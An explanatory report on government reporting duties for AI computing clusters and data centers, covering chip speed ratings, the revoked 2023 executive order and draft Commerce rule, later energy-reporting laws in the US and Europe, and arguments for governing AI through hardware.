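# Data-center and cluster reporting as a way to keep track of AI development

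## Computing clusters and how their size is measured

Cluster reporting requires the owner or operator of a large computing cluster to tell a government that the cluster exists, where it is and how large it is, whatever it is used for. A computing cluster is a group of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one task together. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100. Governments are interested in this hardware because large AI models need so much of it. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) argue that data centers offer a way to estimate what different actors are capable of. A cluster's size is usually measured in operations per second, and a reporting rule has to specify the technical choices that this figure depends on.

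### From chip to data center

The smallest working unit in a data center is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. A server for AI work holds several AI chips (NVIDIA sells a standard one with eight H100s) alongside ordinary processors and memory. Operators stack servers in racks, which supply power and a network connection, and join many racks into a cluster. The data center is the whole facility, including the computers, power supply, cooling, backup generators and security.

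One data center may house several clusters, but most house none that matter for tracking AI development. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, which mostly handled work such as banking, video and messaging. They estimated that 335 to 1,325 of these drew more than 10 megawatts (MW), which was then enough to host a cluster for a major training run, though probably only a small fraction did. AI clusters are hard to distinguish from general-purpose ones from the outside because they use similar buildings and servers and differ in their chips and networks.

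The network matters because chips must exchange results during training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. In a common arrangement, each chip takes a different batch of examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over the network, update the parameters and start the next step. If this exchange is slow, every chip sits idle until it finishes.

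A second reason is that large models do not fit in one chip's memory. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model has to be split across chips that exchange intermediate results throughout each step. NVIDIA (2022) designed faster links between servers for models too large for a single machine.

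Sending 350 GB takes about 47 minutes over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection, 28 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, and less than a second over the direct links between H100s in one server. Real systems reduce the delay by using many links at once and calculating while data is in transit, but a training run can have many thousands of steps, and a delay of minutes at each one would make it impractically slow.

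### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict text from a fixed collection. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning involves a good deal of inference because the model has to produce the attempts.

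The same chips can often do all three. NVIDIA advertised the H100 for both training and inference, claiming it was up to 9 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, at training large language models and up to 30 times as fast at inference. Some chips suit one job better than another, since inference is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic, but an owner can move a cluster from training to inference without changing the hardware. A cluster's reported size therefore describes its capacity, and finding out how that capacity is used takes other evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as an unsolved question whether anyone can reliably classify a workload as training, inference or unrelated to AI, for example from patterns in how busy the processors are.

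### Total work and speed

Two units that look almost alike do quite different jobs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a count of FLOP gives the total work in a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a chip or a cluster. The relation is that of kilometers to kilometers per hour:

total FLOP = rated FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

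Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs.

A training-compute threshold applies to the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model, regardless of who owns the machines, while cluster reporting depends on the hardware's FLOP/s, even if no one ever trains a model on it. The 2023 US executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) set both kinds of threshold, at 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

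A developer with a cluster well below the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold can still reach the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP by running it for longer, and the owner of a much larger cluster may use it only for inference. Hardware is installed before the first training run begins, so owners can report a cluster early, but they can only forecast a run's total compute until it ends.

### What 10^20 FLOP/s amounts to

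Converting the cluster figure into a number of chips requires the chip's rated speed, but manufacturers publish several speeds for the same chip, mainly because speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but they take less memory and the chip processes more numbers per second. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory each number takes and doubles the speed.

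NVIDIA rates the large-server version of the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 in 8-bit (a teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s). Both figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip runs faster by skipping numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the ratings are half as high without sparsity. These "dense" ratings are about 990 teraFLOPS in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit, so reaching 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 101,000 chips at the 16-bit rating or about 50,500 at the 8-bit rating.

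The gap is wider on a newer chip, NVIDIA's GB300. Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives its dense 4-bit rating as 15 petaFLOPS (1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s). NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 petaFLOPS in 16-bit and 720 in 8-bit, or 5 and 10 per chip. Wccftech lists 10 as the sparse 8-bit rating and 5 as the dense one, so NVIDIA's 16-bit figure is presumably sparse too, which would make the dense 16-bit rating about 2.5 petaFLOPS. At these dense ratings, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s needs 40,000 GB300s (556 racks) in 16-bit and about 6,700 (93 racks) in 4-bit.

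| Chip | Number format of the rating | Dense FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 10^20 FLOP/s | Days for those chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 | 29 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 58 |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 | 29 |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5.0 × 10^15 | 20,000 | 58 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^16 | 6,700 | 174 |

The last column assumes 40% utilization as an example. At that rate, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations each second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same run takes 39 days at 30% utilization and 23 days at 50%. The lower rows take longer because their clusters are rated in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so they reach 10^20 FLOP/s with fewer chips and are slower at 16-bit work. Although all five rows describe a "10^20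 FLOP/s cluster", the time for the same training run ranges from about one month to almost six.

The best-documented comparison for physical scale is Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), it was the world's leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips (H100s and the closely related H200s), a speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit and a power requirement of about 300 MW. That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the building's power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be half the size of Colossus and draw about 150 MW, as much as seven or eight of the typical new data centers of 2023. The paper estimates that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, so the chips and network for the smaller cluster would cost around $3.5 billion, though the true figure could be about three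 times higher or lower.

Other estimates are reasonably close to the 1.5 kW figure. Pilz and colleagues estimate the power of most clusters by multiplying the chip's maximum draw (700 watts for an H100) by 2.03 to account for the network and the other equipment in the servers, then by about 1.1 for cooling and other losses in the building. This gives 1.56 kW per H100. Pilz and Heim had earlier used a simpler calculation, based on the rated power of an eight-chip server, which leaves out the building's cooling and other losses and gives just under 1.3 kW. So 100,000 H100s need between 125 and 160 MW at peak, though average consumption is usually lower.

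### Which clusters a rule catches

The executive order set its threshold at a "theoretical maximum" of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" but named no number format. In the week of the signing, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that it was unclear whether the government meant 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. It thought 16 was most likely because AI companies usually quote their speeds that way. Depending on the format, a cluster would need between about 25,000 H100 chips (8-bit with sparsity) and about 1.5 million (64-bit) to reach the threshold. The 64-bit reading is far-fetched because that format is used for scientific simulation, and Pilz and colleagues treat only 32, 16 and 8 bits as relevant to AI in the years they studied. But the readings a company could defend in good faith still differ by a factor of two or four.

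In 16-bit arithmetic, a hypothetical cluster of 60,000 H100s runs at 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s and one of 10,000 GB300s runs at 2.5 × 10^19, so neither owner has to report. In 8-bit, the H100 cluster doubles to 1.2 × 10^20, which is above the reporting threshold, while the GB300 cluster stays below it at 5 × 10^19. If the rule uses the highest dense rating in any format, both owners must report, and the GB300 cluster counts as the larger one because it reaches 1.5 × 10^20 in 4-bit, a format for which the H100 has no rating. Yet the GB300 cluster is less than half as fast as the H100 cluster in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which both can do.

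The words "for training AI" point toward the formats that developers actually use in training, which supports the 16-bit reading for 2023. But these formats change. Training relied mainly on 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, shifted to 16-bit late in that decade and seemed to be moving to 8-bit by 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Under a rule tied to current practice, the owner of the 60,000 H100s would have to start reporting after switching to 8-bit training, even without buying more chips. An official would have trouble noticing the switch, because developers seldom disclose which formats they use. The H100 complicates this further because its software can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit from one layer of a model to the next, so a single training run can mix the two.

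A drafter can remove the ambiguity by naming a number format, though any choice has a drawback. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of about 500 clusters, measured trends in speed at dense 16-bit arithmetic, which 92% of the systems they analyzed support. They conceded that this misses the gains companies have made by moving to shorter formats. Using the highest available rating would have overstated the power of clusters from the early 2020s that supported 8-bit arithmetic, because few developers trained that way then. The 16-bit figure seems the better default for a reporting rule because it lets a regulator compare this year's clusters with last year's, but the rule would need a second figure once most training uses a shorter format.

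Another option is to multiply each rating by the number of bits. The H100 then scores the same in 16-bit as in 8-bit, and the sixfold gap between the GB300's 16-bit and 4-bit ratings shrinks to a factor of 1.5.

Even with these adjustments, FLOP/s doesn't fully describe a cluster. Two clusters with the same rating can differ in memory and in the speed of their links, and slow links may make a cluster poorly suited to training. Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem which specifications best identify the hardware that matters, and they cite NVIDIA's A800 as a case in which regulators chose poorly. The chip complied with the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022, but it could still do complex AI work and sold well in China until new controls followed a year later.

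## Laws and draft rules that ask owners to report data centers

The United States had a cluster reporting duty from October 2023 to January 2025. President Joe Biden created it in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and the Commerce Department produced one survey and one draft rule before his successor revoked the order. Since then, legislators and energy agencies have again focused on data centers, mostly to plan electricity grids and measure pollution. Their reporting thresholds are in kilowatts or megawatts instead of operations per second, and cover much smaller facilities.

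### The cluster clause of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the order requires any company, individual or other organization that acquires, develops or possesses "a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report it, including its existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2(a)(i) requires companies that develop large models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) cover the foreign customers of cloud companies.

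The order doesn't define "possess", so it can be unclear who must report when several companies share a site. A developer that installs its own chips in a rented building clearly possesses the cluster. If the developer rents the chips too, the cloud company that bought them is the more natural one to report, and the government would learn that the cluster exists but not who uses it.

Section 4.2(b)(ii) contains the size test. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, a cluster met the test if its machines were in a single data center, were "transitively connected" by links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for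 training AI". "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to machine B, and B has one to machine C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between them.

An owner with 120,000 H100s on one fast network in one data center has to report them, because together they reach 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the owner divides the chips equally between two data centers, each cluster reaches 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and neither meets the reporting threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The same is true if all the chips stay in one building but the two halves are joined by a link of only 50 Gbit/s. That link would slow down any training run across all 120,000 chips, which is a drawback for an owner who wants such a run. It matters much less to an owner who only runs finished models, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data with each other.

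### The January 2024 survey and the draft rule

Biden gave the department 90 days, which ended on January 28, 2024. On January 26 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and surveys of defense-related industries, issued a mandatory survey. It went to companies that the Bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the large models that the order covered. A company that owned a big cluster but only rented it out might not have received the survey. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters companies reported.

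The Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed an ongoing reporting duty in its draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published on September 11, 2024, with a month for public comment. The rule applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country.

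Under the draft, a company would email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October. It would list any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above the size threshold that it was acquiring or developing, or planned to within the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. After its first report, a company would have to file every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

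A company that expected to take over a finished cluster of 120,000 H100s on September 1, 2025 would have had to list it by April 15, because that notice covered everything planned up to October 15. If the Bureau had sent its questions on May 1, the answers would have been due on May 31, three months before the handover. A company building its own cluster might have had to give notice up to six months before construction began, but the draft didn't define "developing", so it is hard to know when the duty would have started.

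The Bureau also changed the definition of a cluster:

| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | Draft rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | None |
| Network links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not mentioned | Counts as two operations |
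| Number format | Not named | Not named |

The Bureau excluded sparsity, so about 25,000 H100s would not be enough to require a report. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations follows industry practice and prevents a company from halving its reported speed. But the Bureau did not name a number format, so it remained unclear whether to use the H100's 8-bit rating or its 16-bit rating, which is half as high.

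The higher network threshold probably made little difference in 2024. NVIDIA's standard H100 server has 400 Gbit/s ports, while the earlier A100 server had 200 Gbit/s ports, so the change mainly exempted older clusters that were already too small to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Dropping the single-data-center condition may have mattered more, because two neighboring buildings joined by fast links could now count as one cluster. However, the draft kept the phrase "data center networking" and did not specify whether long-distance fiber would qualify.

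The draft was weaker on what the government would learn about clusters. It listed four topics for the follow-up questions, all about models: training activities, ownership of the finished parameters, safety tests, and other information on safety and reliability. The Bureau could ask about other topics, and presumably would have asked for each cluster's location and computing power, since the order required both. But the draft left those questions to instructions the Bureau had not yet written.

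The draft also had a gap in what triggered a report. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the draft's operative text covered "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and planned no other would not have had to report. The Bureau's introduction to the draft suggests that it meant to include such companies, so the gap looks like a drafting error that a final rule could have fixed.

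The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The low figure is plausible, since the world's leading cluster half a year later was only twice the threshold size. But the Bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, so it is odd that it could not rule out zero. It may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing confidential answers.

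### The disputes over the draft

The legal dispute was about the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in support of national defense. Critics of the order thought it stretched the act beyond its purpose, which is to make sure the country can produce what its defense needs. To them, demanding safety test results from a company with no defense contract looked more like regulating a new technology, and they thought Congress should decide whether to do that.

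The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the act defines national defense to include homeland security and authorizes the president to collect information for studies of what US industry can contribute. The Bureau argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many US companies are developing advanced models or have the hardware to do so.

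This reply is stronger for clusters than for models. Counting large clusters is close to an ordinary survey of industrial capacity, such as a count of shipyards. Questions about how a company tests its model for dangerous behavior are less like such a survey, though the Bureau argued that they were relevant because unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment. A permanent duty to report every quarter is also harder to call a "study" than a single survey is. The order was revoked before a court could rule on the question.

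The complaint about burden was weaker, at least at first. The Bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly filing, which is very little for the owner of a cluster that costs billions of dollars. But the estimate covers an open-ended set of questions, and the number of respondents would have grown as more companies passed a fixed threshold. The Bureau acknowledged that growth and said updating the thresholds might limit it.

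Keeping the reports secret was a more serious problem. A government list of the largest clusters, with their computing power and the owners' plans for the next six months, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, a saboteur or a competitor. Large data centers are hard to hide, and permits and utility records already reveal many of their addresses, so the added danger comes mostly from collecting everything in one file, along with details that can't be seen from outside.

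The Bureau promised to treat every submission as confidential. The Defense Production Act prohibits disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defense. That protects companies against publication but not against a break-in. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it, but proposed that companies send their first notices by email. A final rule would have needed a secure filing system and probably some limit on how many officials could see the whole list.

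These objections are not unique to AI. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines, which are another kind of data center. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, two mining companies sued, complaining that the survey was rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it. The EIA routinely collects energy data, so a survey can be challenged over its speed and procedure even when its subject is ordinary.

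### What the revocation ended

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on models and clusters, along with the provisional thresholds. The Bureau had not finalized its rule, and the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. The order therefore produced no information on clusters beyond whatever the January 2024 survey had gathered, shortly before the industry began to grow very fast.

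The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the act's information powers, a later president could order a new survey of cluster owners without a new statute, but this would revive the dispute over the scope of those powers.

### The return through energy law

#### California

California's first attempts to require data-center reporting failed in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required owners to report their data centers' water use, writing that he was reluctant to impose requirements "without understanding the full impact on businesses and the consumers of their technology" (CalMatters, 2025). A separate bill on electricity use stalled in a Senate committee.

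Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried again in January 2026 with AB 1577. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described a version that covered data centers of 500 kilowatts (kW) or more and required monthly reports. The California Chamber of Commerce criticized the bill as "a high-frequency, highly intrusive reporting regime", according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators then raised the threshold twentyfold, to 10 megawatts (MW), and required reports at least once a year instead of every month. Newsom signed the bill on September 21, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) lists it as Chapter 434 of that year's statutes.

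The final text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) reproduces, requires information at three points:

- When applying for a local permit that involves official discretion, the owner or operator estimates the data center's yearly electricity use, on-site generation and noise.
- When the data center receives power, the operator gives the state's Energy Commission its name, address, floor area and expected peak capacity, among other things.
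- At least once a year after that, the operator reports the highest load, the total energy use and the electrical capacity of the installed computing equipment, normally broken down by month.

The permit estimate can reach a city or county before construction starts, so it is one of the earliest signs of a new facility that any of these laws provides. The act exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research facilities, so a public university's supercomputer would probably not be listed. The Energy Commission may publish only anonymized totals. It must also set the filing dates and include its first required assessment of data centers' electricity demand in a report due in 2029.

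#### Congress

Two matching bills would require reporting nationwide, at a higher threshold. Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 on June 8, 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced S. 4727 a day later. S. 4727, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers facilities of more than 50 MW that house equipment for training or running AI models. It treats adjacent or otherwise connected sites as one facility. Operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste.

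The House bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 predecessor would have created voluntary reporting with no threshold. The new version allows fines if an operator is more than six months late, but doesn't specify an amount. If the two current bills don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

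Unlike the Bureau's draft, the two bills would require the EPA to publish the reports as far as practicable, though it could withhold confidential business information. Publication would help outside researchers, but it would also create the kind of public list of sites that critics of the 2024 rule worried about. The list would not include figures for computing power.

A rival proposal from Senator Dick Durbin sets the reporting threshold at 25 MW. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators to report their energy and water use month by month and forecast both for at least five years, ten times as far ahead as the Bureau's draft required. Operators would report to their state, or to federal agencies if the state had no program. Negligent violations of the federal duty would carry a penalty of $20,000 a day. The public would see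 only aggregated figures.

#### The federal energy survey

The EIA already has the power to require reports, but it moved more slowly after the cryptocurrency case. In March 2026 it started voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. According to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*, the pilots cover 196 companies and include questions on energy sources, electricity use, the site, cooling and "server metrics". In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA said it expected to finish the pilots by September 30 and then develop a mandatory survey, with public notice and comment.

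The EIA's proposal followed on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that the survey covers data centers of 1 MW or more and would have about 1,400 respondents, with comments open until January 26, 2027. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), gives the form number as EIA-872 and the planned first year as 2027. It adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to file.

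According to the same report, which draws on foreign coverage, federal energy regulators have approved a proposal under which utilities would list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The utilities would supply the information, so the government would not have to rely on the data centers' own accounts.

#### Europe

The European Union has required reports for longer, under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW must report to a European database every year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. Operators give each facility's location, owner, operator, energy use, water use and waste heat, and the public sees aggregated figures. Unlike most of these laws, the directive also requires a measure of server capacity, but the measure comes from tests of general-purpose servers and would be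 a poor guide to the speed of AI chips.

The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to make data centers more secure, but it would also produce a list of them. The version the government introduced in November 2025 treats data centers as essential services once their computing equipment reaches 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the facility only for itself. Their operators would have to identify themselves to the regulator, protect their systems and report serious incidents.

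### Power thresholds in chips and FLOP/s

To convert a power threshold into computing capacity, we can use Pilz and colleagues' estimate that each H100 needs 1.56 kW, including cooling and other building losses. A data center with 10 MW of total capacity could then power about 6,400 H100s (10,000 kW ÷ 1.56 kW). At 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they would reach 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total. The EU and UK thresholds count only the computing equipment, so the figure for them is about 1.42 kW per H100.

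| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | 16-bit FLOP/s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | In force | 500 kW (equipment) | 350 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 23 years |
| EIA survey | Proposed November 2026 | 1 MW | 640 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 12 years |
| UK cybersecurity bill | Introduced November 2025 | 1 MW (equipment) | 700 | 7.0 × 10^17 | 11 years |
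| California AB 1577 | Signed September 2026 | 10 MW | 6,400 | 6.3 × 10^18 | 15 months |
| S. 4213 | Introduced March 2026 | 25 MW | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6 months |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | Introduced June 2026 | 50 MW | 32,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3 months |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | About 160 MW (converted) | 101,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1 month |

The last column assumes 40% utilization and a facility used only for the training run. On those assumptions, a data center just below 50 MW could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months, a practical length of time for a developer, and its operator would not have to report under the two AI bills. A data center just below California's 10 MW threshold would take 15 months. The run is not feasible at a single site of 1 MW or less, so thresholds that low are useful mainly for finding smaller sites that might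 work together.

Every threshold in the table would cover a cluster of H100s as large as the one in the executive order, but the resulting list would be much longer. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, whereas the Bureau expected at most 15, and many of the additional facilities will have nothing to do with AI. An official looking for AI clusters would have to filter those out, although sorting by size would quickly remove most of them.

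The conversion assumes that all of the power goes to H100s, so it gives something close to an upper limit for an actual facility. If a Californian operator reports 40,000 kW of installed computing equipment, the building could hold about 28,000 H100s, with a combined speed of 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If half of the power feeds ordinary servers, the number of H100s falls to 14,000, and if the building has no AI chips, it is zero. Chips that do more work per watt would raise the speed limit. A regulator can use the report to rule out a very large H100 cluster at the site, but cannot tell from it whether the site hosts any AI cluster.

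### Chips, owners, tenants and workloads

The type of chip is the most useful fact missing from the reports in AB 1577, S. 4727 and S. 4213. The number and model of the chips would turn an upper limit into a reasonable estimate of the cluster's speed, and the owner has both on its purchase invoices. S. 4727 comes closest, because it includes "performance per watt" among the things the EPA would tell operators how to calculate. If the agency defined performance as FLOP/s in a named number format, multiplying that figure by the power of the equipment would give the cluster's speed. But the bill leaves the definition to the agency, which would choose it for environmental reasons and might prefer a different one.

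A report may also fail to name the owner of the chips. AB 1577 places the duty to report on whoever oversees daily operations for the whole facility, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment". Suppose a property company supplies the space and power for a 60 MW building, a cloud company owns the chips, and an AI developer rents all of them for two years. The state would receive the property company's name, but not the cloud company's or the developer's. Under the executive order, the cloud company would have been the most likely of the three to report, if its cluster was large enough. Its report wouldn't have named the developer either, but it would have identified a business that knows who the developer is.

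S. 4727 would have the EPA examine ownership and leasing arrangements in a one-time study of environmental effects, but the yearly reports would not cover these arrangements. Industry groups are likely to resist adding them. During the debate over AB 1577, they raised concerns about sensitive data, and the final act bars the state from disclosing energy figures for a specific customer.

Energy reports give some information about workload, which the executive order's cluster clause did not, because it covered only capacity. A California operator's figures for monthly energy use and peak load will show whether the equipment is running and roughly how hard, but not what it is running. S. 4727 is slightly more informative because a facility has to report only if it houses equipment for AI, though the bill's definition does not distinguish training from inference.

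*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress have the EIA collect electricity use by type of AI workload, separating training from inference. A developer that runs its own cluster could probably supply this from the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, but a property company that leases to a tenant sees only the tenant's total electricity use. The rule would therefore have to require the tenant either to report the figures itself or to give them to the property company.

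## Three views on what a regulator should watch

President Biden's 2023 order required reports from both cluster owners and model developers, while California's AB 1577 places the duty on data-center operators. Researchers disagree about which of these a regulator should focus on. Some favor hardware, because nobody can build or run a large model without it. Others think the link between hardware and a model's abilities is weak or weakening. A third group would start with the few companies that develop the most advanced models and require them to explain what they are doing.

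### The case for watching hardware

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for watching hardware. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"), and a government could try to track any of these. Sastry and colleagues favor compute because developers of the most advanced models need enormous amounts of it, and because it is easier to find and measure than the rest.

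Sastry and colleagues base the first premise on the growth of training runs. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. Over ten years, doubling every six months multiplies compute by about a million, while doubling every two years multiplies compute per dollar by only 32. Developers made up the difference by spending far more, mostly on larger clusters. They were willing to do so because of "scaling laws", the regular way in which a model's errors on its training task fall as compute, data and parameters increase. Sastry and colleagues admit that these laws predict less reliably how well a model will do any particular job.

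The second premise rests on four properties of compute:

- Detectability. A large cluster needs tens of thousands of chips, a building that can cover several football fields, local permits and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues wrote of clusters that drew dozens of megawatts, and a year later Colossus needed about 300. An owner could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding one doesn't reveal which models are in it.
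- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- Quantifiability. An official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network links. The confusion over number formats shows that this is harder than it sounds, but it is much easier than measuring the talent of a research team.
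- Supply chain concentration. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Excludability matters most for rules that deny people access to chips, such as export controls. It also helps with reporting, because every cluster is controlled by someone a government can question. Concentration helps because a few companies' sales records cover most existing chips, and an official could compare those records with owners' reports.

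Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

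These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgments, and a critic could dispute individual cells, but the low ratings for the trained model are important to their argument. They argue that a government that policed only how people use AI would act too late. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal the parameters, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it before any customer has used it. They expect any system to include rules on use, but they want the government to track development as well, and they think compute is the easiest input to track.

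#### The argument from persistence

Unlike the first, a second argument for watching hardware doesn't depend on training runs staying large. Developers need chips for everything they do, including training, the experiments that come before it, and inference. Inference was already the larger part of the work before ChatGPT. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the company's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and an NVIDIA estimate of 80 to 90%. If developers find a better method, they will use their chips differently but still need them, so a rule about hardware should outlast a rule about training.

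Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses 80% of their computing time in one year for a single training run. The next year it uses 20% for a training run, 30% for experiments and 50% for inference. The training run's total FLOP falls by three-quarters, perhaps to below a legal threshold, while the developer's entry in a cluster register stays the same. An official reading the register would know that the developer could still do a great deal of AI work, but not that it had changed how it used the chips.

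The argument supports cluster reporting only if the chips stay in clusters large enough to report. Developers could need more and more chips in total and still keep them in smaller groups. Sastry and colleagues noted that training spread across many data centers might make clusters harder to detect.

#### Barnett's argument for keeping the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments have reason to locate hardware even if they have no use for the information now. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that governments may one day conclude that further development is too risky and would then need to prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute. To enforce this, they would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers, which requires knowing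 where the chips are.

Barnett also argues that governments should identify stockpiles of AI chips now, at home and abroad. Once many owners in many countries hold the chips, a government will struggle to find them all, and he classes losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. Nobody knows how much spread is too much, so a government that waits for a clear warning may get it too late. His minimum for transparency includes mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles, AI capabilities and incidents.

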